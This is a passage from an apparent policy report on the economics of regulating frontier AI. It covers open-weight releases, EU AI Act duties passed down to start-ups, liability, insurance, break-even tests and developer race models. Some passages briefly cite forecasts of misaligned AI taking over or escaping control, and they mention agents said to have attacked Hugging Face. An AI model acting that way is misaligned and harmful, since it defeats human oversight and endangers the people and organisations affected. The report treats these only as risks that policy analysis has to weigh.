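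Some frontier duties therefore work differently for open-weight models. Incident reporting may cost their developers less, but it also gives the government less information, because the developers do not see most of what users do with the models. Testing before release is more important, since a regulator that discovers a problem afterwards cannot order a recall.

As critics of SB 1047 warned, a strict rule could also hurt the start-ups and researchers who depend on open-weight models. They can run such a model on their own computers, keep their data private and adapt the model to a particular job. The start-up with the contract-reading tool could install an open-weight model at a law firm that refuses to send confidential documents to an outside company. The model's developer could not then change or withdraw it.

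Open-weight models can be much cheaper too. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. If so, losing access to models like these would hurt start-ups more than it would have two years ago.

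Defenders also use these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, says this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, cannot change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

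If a binding law exempted open-weight models altogether, a developer could avoid review by choosing the kind of release that is hardest to reverse. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones so far. A better compromise might be to let a developer offer a new model through its own service first and publish the weights after testing. The delay would matter less to users who could already try the model through that service, but it would still affect those who need to run it privately.

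Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" model, distilled from its main one and no more than 5% of its size, to preserve some of the research benefits when the largest models stay closed. They estimate the direct cost at $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, which would be trivial for a frontier developer. But the main experiments they cite transferred safety fixes between models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether fixes would carry over to a frontier model. The proposal would also do little for start-ups, because the small models are not meant to compete commercially with the originals.

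### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Does it help firms grow past the line? | Does it catch risk below the line? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the threshold | Only if it rises | Only if it falls | Less predictable |
| Use capability triggers | Partly | Yes, if the tests work | Someone must test exempt models |
| Offer a safe harbour or phase in duties | Yes | Only if it requires testing | Can become a checklist |
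| Regulate use | Yes | Partly | Reaches many harmless firms; hard to enforce on private computers |

Updating the threshold is the simplest remedy, but legislators first have to decide whether to raise it to account for larger training runs or lower it to account for better algorithms. Replacing compute with another measure, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, would help if compute stopped tracking risk, but it could subject a company to a different test halfway through a two-year project.

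Capability triggers tie the duties to what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use these triggers in their safety plans to decide when a model needs stronger security and tighter release controls. A regulator could adopt similar ones, but it would have to make the companies' definitions consistent.

The EU combines the two approaches. Developers of models above its compute threshold can argue for an exemption and, as Pinsent Masons notes, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities. This corrects mistakes in both directions, but a small developer can't be sure in advance that the Commission won't designate its model.

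Government testing would address the objection that exempt developers must pay to prove they are harmless. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have already tested open-weight models, and CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable of them at cyber tasks at its release. At AISI's prices, ten runs of GLM-5.2 on the simulated network would cost about $460 in computation. Designing the test and interpreting the results cost far more, but the government would pay for the design once and could use it on many models.

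A safe harbour could use such tests to tell small developers where they stand. One that passed a published set would know it was exempt from the heavier duties, whatever its training compute. The tests would need frequent updates because a model could pass them all and still have a dangerous skill that nobody had thought to check. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours that would protect outside evaluators from legal action when they look for such skills.

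Phasing in duties as revenue rises addresses firms' reluctance to grow past the threshold. Suppose the $20 million compliance cost rose steadily from zero at $500 million of revenue to the full amount at $1 billion. Each extra dollar of sales would then add four cents of compliance cost. A company with a 30% margin would keep 26 cents of that dollar as profit, so growth would remain profitable throughout. In practice, an audit cannot be phased in gradually, but a law could require a published plan at $500 million, outside testing at $750 million and a full audit at $1 billion, with each step adding less cost than the single $20 million jump.

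Rules on use apply regardless of how much computation went into a model. They can be used to punish a criminal who attacks a hospital with a small open-weight model, even if the model's developer had no duties at all. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes also controlling who may obtain dangerous capabilities, because current frameworks address developers much more than users. A company could enforce such limits on a closed model by checking its customers. But once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone who has them can pass a copy to someone who would have failed the check.

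## Whether rules on model developers help smaller firms build applications

The start-up with the contract-reading tool has few or no duties under the frontier laws. Anderljung and colleagues expect such laws to help it as well. They suggest that smaller firms can build on a model with more confidence if upstream developers have to deal with problems in the model itself. Savings or extra sales at the downstream firms would then offset part of what a frontier developer spends on compliance.

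### How the help would reach a start-up

The model's developer can inspect and retrain the model, so it tests the model and fixes the problems it finds. One round of testing serves every application built on the model. The developer then gives the firms building those applications its test results and a description of what the model does badly. A start-up only has to check its own use, such as whether its tool notices an unusual termination clause in a lease.

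Suppose 1,000 firms build on the same model and each spends $100,000 testing it. They spend $100 million in total, mostly on repeating each other's work. If the developer tests the model once for $5 million and each firm spends $10,000 on its own checks, the total is $15 million. The shared test saves money once 56 firms rely on it, and popular models have far more customers than that. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for renting and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

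The saving depends on how much of the builders' work the upstream test replaces.

| Illustrative case, 1,000 builders | Upstream test | Builders' own checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upstream test | None | $100 million | $100 million |
| Upstream test replaces nine-tenths of their work | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Upstream test replaces a fifth of their work | $5 million | $80 million | $85 million |
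| Upstream test covers only catastrophic risks | $5 million | $100 million | $105 million |

The last row is closest to the American state laws. Requiring the developer to test whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent may make the public safer, but it saves the start-up nothing, because the start-up was never going to run that test on its own tool.

The example also assumes that all 1,000 builders would otherwise have tested the model, but a firm with $5 million in revenue might well skip a $100,000 test. If only 100 builders would have paid for one, the industry would have spent $10 million without the rule and would spend $15 million with it. The rule would then raise total costs by $5 million, but the other 900 firms would get a tested model and their products would be better.

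It is also unclear whether a law is needed to make developers run the shared test. A developer that could save its customers $90 million by spending $5 million on the test has a good commercial reason to run it, and frontier developers already publish test results in their system cards. Two older theories explain when the market might not provide the shared test.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

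In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm.

Suppose a flaw in a base model will cause $2 million of losses, spread evenly over 1,000 firms that build applications on it. The developer could fix the flaw for $200,000, or each firm could work around it for $5,000. If the firms bear the losses, none will spend $5,000 to avoid losing $2,000, so the harm will happen unless they jointly pay the developer to fix the flaw. That would be hard for 1,000 firms to organise, and most would not know the flaw existed. If the developer bears the losses, it will spend the $200,000 to avoid losing $2 million.

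The same principle often places the duty downstream, on those who build or use the application. If the tool misreads Danish leases because the start-up never tried it on one, the start-up could have prevented the error most cheaply. The same is true of a lawyer who signs off a summary without opening the contract. The case for a duty on the model developer is strongest for dangers that come from the model's general abilities, whatever the application. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argued on related grounds that the EU's original plan to regulate AI mainly by its use was too static, because models that can do many things and learn new tasks do not fit a fixed list of uses.

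### Minimum standards when buyers cannot judge quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose half of the available models are reliable and worth 100 to a builder, and half are unreliable and worth 40. A builder who can't tell the difference will pay at most 70. If a reliable model costs 80 to supply, its developer leaves the market. Builders soon realise that only unreliable models are left and pay at most 40. If those cost 30 to supply, each sale creates a gain of 10, compared with the 20 that selling a reliable model would have created.

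A minimum standard that kept unreliable models off the market would bring the reliable ones back. Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that such standards are more likely to help when buyers care a great deal about quality, when quality is cheap to improve, and when few buyers would be content with a cheap, low-quality version.

A standard can also be too high. In the example, suppose the paperwork needed to prove reliability raises the cost of a reliable model from 80 to 95 without making it any more useful. Each sale then creates a gain of only 5, which is worse than having no standard. If the cost rises above 100, nobody sells anything. Leland found that an industry setting its own standard is more likely to set it too high than too low, because a high standard keeps out competitors and raises prices. A frontier licence that relied heavily on the leading developers'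 own methods would carry this risk.

How well the theory fits AI depends on the kind of quality. A start-up can run its own contracts through several models to see which makes the fewest mistakes, read public benchmarks, and change supplier. But it can't easily discover a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests, or a weakness that appears only when someone deliberately attacks the model. A minimum standard for rare and hidden failures would therefore help small firms more than one for ordinary accuracy.

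### What the EU requires developers to pass down

The EU AI Act writes much of this mechanism into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep two sets of documents. The first, which the authorities can request, describes how the developer trained and tested the model and gives the evaluation results. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer must offer the second set proactively.

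The list of what builders must receive is less helpful than that general duty suggests. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII*, it includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, licence, input format and maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training and testing data, but not test results. The start-up would learn whether the model could take in a 300-page contract, but perhaps not how often it made mistakes with one. The duty to explain limitations may provide some of this information, although a developer can still protect its trade secrets. A regulator can obtain the test results on request, but the start-up may not receive them, even though having them would save it money.

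Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documents unless their models pose systemic risk. Builders can examine and test such models for themselves, which makes up for some of the missing documentation. But this shifts the cost of testing back to the builders, and small firms often choose these models because they have little money.

The Act does not settle who must comply after someone modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission tried to answer this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a firm that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

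The leading laboratory in the earlier comparison of thresholds trained its model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the limit would be about 1.3 × 10^26. The start-up adapted the model with 10^21 and would have to use about 130,000 times as much to exceed the limit. Builders may not know how much computation the developer used, and the minimum documentation does not include it. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a builder who can't estimate the figure should set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other. The start-up would still have used less than 1/3,000 of the first of these limits.

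Even a firm that reached the limit would only have to document its changes and the new data it used. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. This is about as much protection as a small firm could ask for, though the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

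A start-up is much more likely to take on heavy duties by changing its product's purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own brand on one, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Freshfields gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose. If the start-up turned its contract reader into a tool for screening job applicants, it would be responsible for the new system even if it had used very little computation. The original provider would have to cooperate and supply information.

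These duties will not apply before December 2027. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility divides along the supply chain. A start-up choosing its next product that month could not be sure which product changes would make it liable, even though it could calculate its computation precisely.

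### The 2023 dispute over who should carry the burden

European governments and businesses had argued about this division before the Act was final. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose base models) follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The broadcaster DW reported that the three governments warned that strict rules would hurt European developers such as Germany's Aleph Alpha.

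The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of small technology firms, argued in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that without binding rules, dominant developers would shift the responsibility for compliance to the small firms that used their models. The Alliance wanted an independent body to assess the developers of very large models, which would be identified by computing power, number of end users and number of business users. Its proposal would have placed few demands on start-ups that trained their own models. The Alliance's earlier statement, *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, explained that its members were exposed because they could not afford to train advanced models and rented them from a handful of companies.

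Larger industry groups sided with the governments. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues NTA leaders statement* (2023), a letter from 33 industry associations, asked the EU not to regulate foundation models "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". It cited Commission data suggesting that a firm with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 on compliance to bring a single AI product to market. CIO Insider India reported that the signatories supported the three governments' proposal and wanted to limit the rules on foundation models to transparency requirements.

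The €300,000 figure applies to the firm selling the product, so it does not settle whether model developers should have more duties. It would be a good argument for rules on developers if their work let the small firm skip half of its own, but an argument against such rules if they only added a second layer of cost.

Both sides said they were protecting small companies, but they meant different ones. Aleph Alpha trained models and would have had to comply with rules on model developers. The Alliance's typical member bought access to someone else's model and hoped to benefit from those rules. A rule can help the second kind of company while burdening the first, which is why the Alliance wanted a threshold high enough to exempt European start-ups.

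The three governments did not get pure self-regulation, because the final Act contains binding duties and sets heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The Alliance had asked for an independent assessment, but under the Act developers carry out the required evaluations themselves and can show that they comply by following a code of practice.

### A model of where safety rules should fall

The Alliance's fear that developers would leave safety to their customers has some support in economic theory. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general developer that builds a technology to some level of safety and a specialist that makes it safer for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each pays its own costs, which rise with the square of its effort.

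In the simplest version, if they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer's profit = s/2 − d²

Specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − d)²

The developer provides safety d, and the final level is s. With no rules, each firm adds 0.25, because further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, so the final level is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two firms already achieve. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.49 itself or leave the market, and it can still just make a profit by supplying it. The developer therefore stops investing. Without the rule, the developer would have kept investing, because if it stopped, the specialist would have added only 0.25 and their shared revenue would have halved.

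The table works through the equations for this rule and two others, keeping the equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
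| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule lowers safety by only 2%, but it cuts the specialist's profit by 97%. That transfer matters much more to small firms than the slight fall in safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of the simple game where both firms share the revenue, some weak rule of this kind will backfire. They found the same pattern when they added performance as a second quality and solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game by computer.

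When a suitable standard applies to both firms, each earns more than it would with no rules. Without the standard, each does too little because half the benefit of its effort goes to the other, and neither can trust the other's promise to do more. The standard makes those promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The third row is the most relevant to frontier laws, which place duties only on the upstream developer. In this case, the specialist gains a lot and the developer loses. But in the full model, the two firms bargain over how to split the revenue after they know the rules. The developer would need about 65% of the revenue to recover its whole loss. The specialist would then earn about 0.21, still slightly more than it earned with no rules.

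This supports the upstream claim only under two generous assumptions. The model assumes that customers pay for every improvement in safety, which leaves out the buyers in Akerlof's market who can't see what they are getting. It also treats safety as a single quantity, so the specialist can build on whatever the developer adds. The model therefore fits a rule about general reliability or security far better than one about catastrophes.

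### Higher prices and restricted access

A model developer can recover its compliance costs by charging builders more. For the largest developers, the increase would be tiny. If a company with $35 billion in revenue spent $20 million on compliance and raised all its prices in proportion, a start-up that paid it $500,000 a year would pay about $290 more. The open-weight developer in the earlier comparison, with revenue of $60 million, would have to raise its prices by a third to cover the same $20 million, and the start-up would pay about $167,000 more. Its customers would probably leave before paying that much. Builders are therefore more likely to lose a cheap supplier than to pay noticeably more to an expensive one.

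Restrictions on what builders may do could hurt them more than prices. Markus Anderljung, the first author of the 2023 paper, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on downstream developers, which is more guarded about upstream rules. In it, Williams and colleagues warn that such rules could stifle innovation and entrench upstream developers. A company responsible for what others do with its model may forbid them to modify it. It may also monitor them more closely and store their conversations for longer. The start-up's customers are law firms, and some would refuse to let another company keep a record of their clients' contracts.

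Some of these restrictions were part of the original proposal. For models with severe risks but some safe uses, Anderljung and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities, limiting fine-tuning and prohibiting certain applications. They also recommend that developers be able to withdraw a model at short notice. They acknowledge in a footnote that this means nobody should use such a model where its sudden withdrawal would itself be too dangerous, unless strong precautions are in place. A small company that wanted to build a tool for emergency rooms would therefore have little confidence that it could rely on such a model.

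In June 2026, a government order made Anthropic switch off two models, which showed its customers how quickly they can lose access. If the start-up's tool stopped working and its customers stopped paying, the start-up would lose about $13,700 in revenue a day, and within a week it would lose more than the $90,000 that the upstream test saved it. It could keep a second model as a backup, but it would have to test that one too.

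A rule on model developers also does not help firms whose supplier falls below its threshold. Several of the cheap open-weight models that start-ups use are below both California's threshold and the EU's, which is lower. A start-up that switches to one of these models to save money or avoid restrictions loses whatever assurance the rule provided.

### Harms that arise in use

Testing a model once is enough for every application only if the applications don't change the model much. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened its safety training. A careful start-up could therefore undo some of the original developer's safety work without noticing. They also cite evidence that improvements made after training often raised a model's scores more than using five times as much computation in training would have. Such changes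 usually take little computation, so the EU's one-third limit spares almost every small firm but would not cover most of the modifications that matter for safety.

A developer can allow for customers' modifications by leaving a safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a buffer. It tests the model with the modifications customers are likely to make and tells them how far they can go before the results no longer hold. A start-up that stayed within those limits would have good reason to rely on the developer's tests. This would be one of the most useful things a rule could require. However, a developer that wants a wide margin may release a model that refuses more requests, including reasonable ones.

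Upstream developers cannot predict what everyone who modifies their models will do. Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and a duty on upstream developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would add duties for downstream developers only if modified models caused enough harm.

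Those duties would apply only to someone who modified a regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to believe that the result might be unacceptably dangerous. That person would then have to register with the authorities and show that the risk was acceptable. The contract start-up would almost certainly be exempt, although a small company might need a lawyer to interpret "reason to believe". Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases of concrete harm from modified models. This is a fair argument for waiting, but they note that such harm is hard to trace.

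### Liability that moves down by contract

A law may place a duty on the upstream developer while a contract shifts the cost of failure to the builder. Orrick suggests that companies use contracts to divide responsibility where the Act leaves it unclear. These contracts often include an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Williams and colleagues note that such a clause could favour either side.

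A developer with thousands of customers usually offers them all the same terms, and a small firm has little chance of changing them. Suppose a hidden flaw in the base model leads to a $2 million claim against the start-up. If its contract stops it from recovering anything from the developer, the start-up must pay two-fifths of a year's revenue for a flaw it could neither see nor fix. This reverses Calabresi's principle, because the developer could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost but has less reason to do so.

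Legislators could ban contract clauses that make small firms pay for defects in the base model. Developers might then charge more or turn away customers in risky fields such as medicine. An indemnity from the developer would probably give a small firm more confidence than any safety report, because it would compensate the firm if the report turned out to be wrong.

### Evidence on adoption and investment

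Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, repeated the claim about confidence when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. She said they would help everyone from start-ups to major developers "to innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. In the 2023 dispute, the small-business alliance warned that by shifting compliance costs to small firms, self-regulation could stifle their adoption of AI, as DW reported. Neither statement came with data on what small firms had done.

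None of the research discussed above compares small firms that received better assurance with similar firms that did not, so it offers no direct evidence that assurance makes small firms adopt more AI or attract more investment. Laufer and colleagues prove results about a hypothetical market. Williams and colleagues think rules on downstream developers may increase consumers' trust and use of AI, but they say the economic effects of rules on modified models still need research.

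Evidence from other fields is only loosely related. Medical device companies got through approval faster once the FDA had published its criteria, but a start-up building applications on someone else's model needs no approval. The GDPR studies show that duties placed on small firms can hurt them, not that duties placed on their suppliers would help. American investors more often joined European deals led by a local investor, which is slightly more encouraging because it suggests that investors value a partner who can judge compliance. A published test of the upstream model might play a similar role.

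Researchers could use the EU's timetable to test whether these rules help small firms. Developers that released a general-purpose model after 2 August 2025 had to provide documentation for firms building on it from the start, while those with older models have until August 2027. Researchers could compare how quickly small firms adopted new and old models of similar price and ability, but newer models tend to be better, and firms may choose them for that reason alone.

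An experiment would give a clearer answer. A developer could give full test results to a random half of the start-ups that applied for access, and only the legal minimum to the rest. If the upstream claim is right, the first group should spend less on testing, launch sooner or raise more money. Researchers should also count how often each group's products fail, because a start-up that relies too much on the upstream test might skip checks it still needs.

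## What unregulated development costs, and how to weigh it

A rule that costs developers and their customers billions of dollars can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. Much of that harm would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer and had no say in what it released.

### Why a developer may take too much risk

If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer while the developer keeps the subscription fee. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will take some risks that are bad for everyone else.

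Lawsuits can correct this by making the company pay. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules that apply in advance. Lawsuits work better when a company understands its risks better than a regulator could, and they are cheap to administer because courts act only after harm occurs. Rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims would struggle to prove who was responsible. Frontier AI seems to meet all three conditions, which is an argument for using both lawsuits and rules.

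A developer's inability to pay for the harm it causes matters most for catastrophes. Suppose that releasing a model without further testing would earn a developer $2 billion but add a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, and their expected loss is only $1 billion. They would expect to gain from the release even if they knew a court would hold the company responsible.

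The largest developers are now worth far more than $100 billion. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Even a company worth that much might still be unable to pay a $1 trillion claim, because its value depends on investors expecting it to keep selling AI, and an accident on that scale could end that expectation before any court reached a verdict.

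*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether insurers could make AI developers more cautious. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would have reason to inspect developers and charge more for risky practices. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, thinks this would help most with catastrophic harm to people who aren't customers, since customers already punish companies for faulty products. He doubts insurers will take on this role by default, and suggests requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. The premiums would be another compliance cost, and the insurer would have to set them without any record of past AI catastrophes.

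### The break-even test

A rule passes a simple cost-benefit test if the harm it prevents is worth more than it costs. If the rule lowers the annual chance of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would cause a loss of L, and the rule costs C a year, the test is:

Δp × L > C

In the earlier illustration, one three-month delay cost $3 billion. If a rule costs that much every year and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion, the rule must cut the annual chance of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points to justify its cost. The table shows the required cut for other costs and losses.

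| Annual cost of the rule | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.03 points | 0.003 points |
| $3 billion | 30 points | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| $30 billion | Impossible | 30 points | 3 points | 0.3 points |

The top row matches the earlier illustrative compliance bill for 15 developers.

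A rule also can't remove more risk than there is. If the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1%, the $3 billion rule must prevent at least 30% of such disasters to justify its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, even a rule that prevented all of them would cost more than the expected losses it prevents.

Estimates of the risk differ widely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes his main figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers go at full speed through an 18-month period of rapid progress. His lower figure is 25%, Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Spread evenly over time, these are about 60% and 0.4% a year. To pass the test for a $1 trillion loss, the $3 billion rule would have to prevent one in 200 disasters at the higher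 rate and four in five at the lower. Both estimates are for a loss of control over AI, which would probably cost far more than $1 trillion.

The test is less useful for extremely large losses. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, the deaths of everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion, and the $3 billion rule would pass even if it cut the chance of that loss by slightly less than one in a million. Nobody could tell whether a rule had done that or had raised the chance by the same amount. The test works better for disasters such as a huge cyberattack than for extinction, because investigators can at least study smaller attacks.

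### How fast society should go

The break-even test treats the risk as fixed, but society may learn more about it over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this learning for a technology that makes many industries more productive but might also do serious damage through misuse. They find that industries should adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

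Faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A technology that improves faster can also do more damage sooner, so it is more valuable to find out whether it is dangerous before depending on it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt too quickly when they ignore some of the harm to others. In the 2023 version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman add that a rule applying equally to every industry helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular industries.

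Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto (not to be confused with Gan), changes the assumption about how society learns. If people discover a technology's faults by using it, they learn less by waiting. According to Gan's summary, learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. A hospital's scheduling tool probably fits this assumption, since its mistakes would show up in use and the hospital could correct them. An AI model that can help design a virus fits it badly, because the first serious mistake might be catastrophic.

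In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2025), Gans considers two competing lines of research, one of which may turn out to be harmful. He finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards usually works better than restricting research beforehand, though this depends on how large the harm is relative to the benefits. This is a useful argument against banning a method just because it might be dangerous, but it is weaker for a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay.

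Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could make everyone richer or kill everyone. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If g is 10%, δ is 1% and v starts at six, the gain of 10% exceeds the expected loss of 6%, so society continues developing AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

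How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. The table shows the results of the equations under two common assumptions, one that every doubling of income is worth the same to people and the other that each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

| Annual chance of extinction | Value of each doubling of income | Years of AI use | Final income | Total chance of extinction |
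|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same as the last | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 1% | Half the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times higher | 4% |
| 2% | Either | None | Unchanged | None |

In the model, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from using AI for 40 years to never using it. The model is therefore a poor basis for choosing a particular speed, but it shows which facts and values people disagree about. It also assumes that people can stop using AI but cannot make it safer.

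Jones drops that assumption in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the cases he examines, it is best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. This supports spending on safety more than it supports regulation, and Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for that spending. The best amount also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

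### Races between developers

Gan's model of competition, unlike these models, explains why a cautious developer might hurry. In it, three laboratories are getting close to building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A laboratory that gets there early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

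Gan calculates how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. If the three acted together, a month would be worth waiting when it removed more risk than their discount rate r, which he sets at 0.25% a month. Competing separately, each waits only if the month removes at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, here three. The first part is three times the discount rate because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second part is the incentive to win the prize, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures of 0.075 for κ and one half for π, the total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the level at which the three laboratories would wait if they acted together.

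| Gan's illustrative case | Computation for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One restrains itself alone | 0.06%; rivals use 35% | Not reported | 57% |
| Common rule, delay capped at 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no cap | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

On these figures, a 12-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. If a catastrophe caused a $1 trillion loss, the delay would reduce the expected loss by $280 billion, so it would be worthwhile if it cost less than about $23 billion a month.

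These numbers depend on the scenario Gan assumes. He chose the value of κ that makes racing laboratories spend half of their computation on capability research, so we can't use the model to test whether competition has that effect. His common rule also maximises the laboratories' joint value and leaves out what customers lose by waiting. Most importantly, delay helps because he assumes that safety researchers learn a lot during it. If they learned nothing, slower progress would only prolong the danger, and even laboratories acting together would not slow down.

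In Gan's model, making developers do more safety work may also help less than expected. If each developer raises the share of computation it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because developers respond by racing harder. He concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed. The same is true of the American state laws. A development licence could limit speed, but it is also the kind of rule most likely to cause expensive delays.

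*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives more reason to hope for voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share once and stick to it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible.

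A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. What the firms do depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no stable arrangement of the kind the paper mainly studies keeps both at a safe pace permanently.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing themselves.
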